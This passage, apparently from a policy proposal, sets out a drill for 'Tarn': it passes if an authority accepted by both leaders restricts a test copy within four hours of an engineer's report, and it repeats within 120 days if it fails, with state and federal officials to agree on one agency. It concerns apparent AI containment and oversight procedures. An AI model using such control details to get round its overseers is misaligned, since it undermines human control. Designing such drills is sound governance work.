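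Tarn passes if someone whose authority both leaders accept restricts the test copy within four hours of the engineer's report. If it fails, it repeats that part of the exercise within 120 days, as under the nuclear rules. The officials should aim to agree within the same four hours on one agency to deal with Tarn. Otherwise, a company with two chief executives could receive different instructions from Sacramento and Washington.
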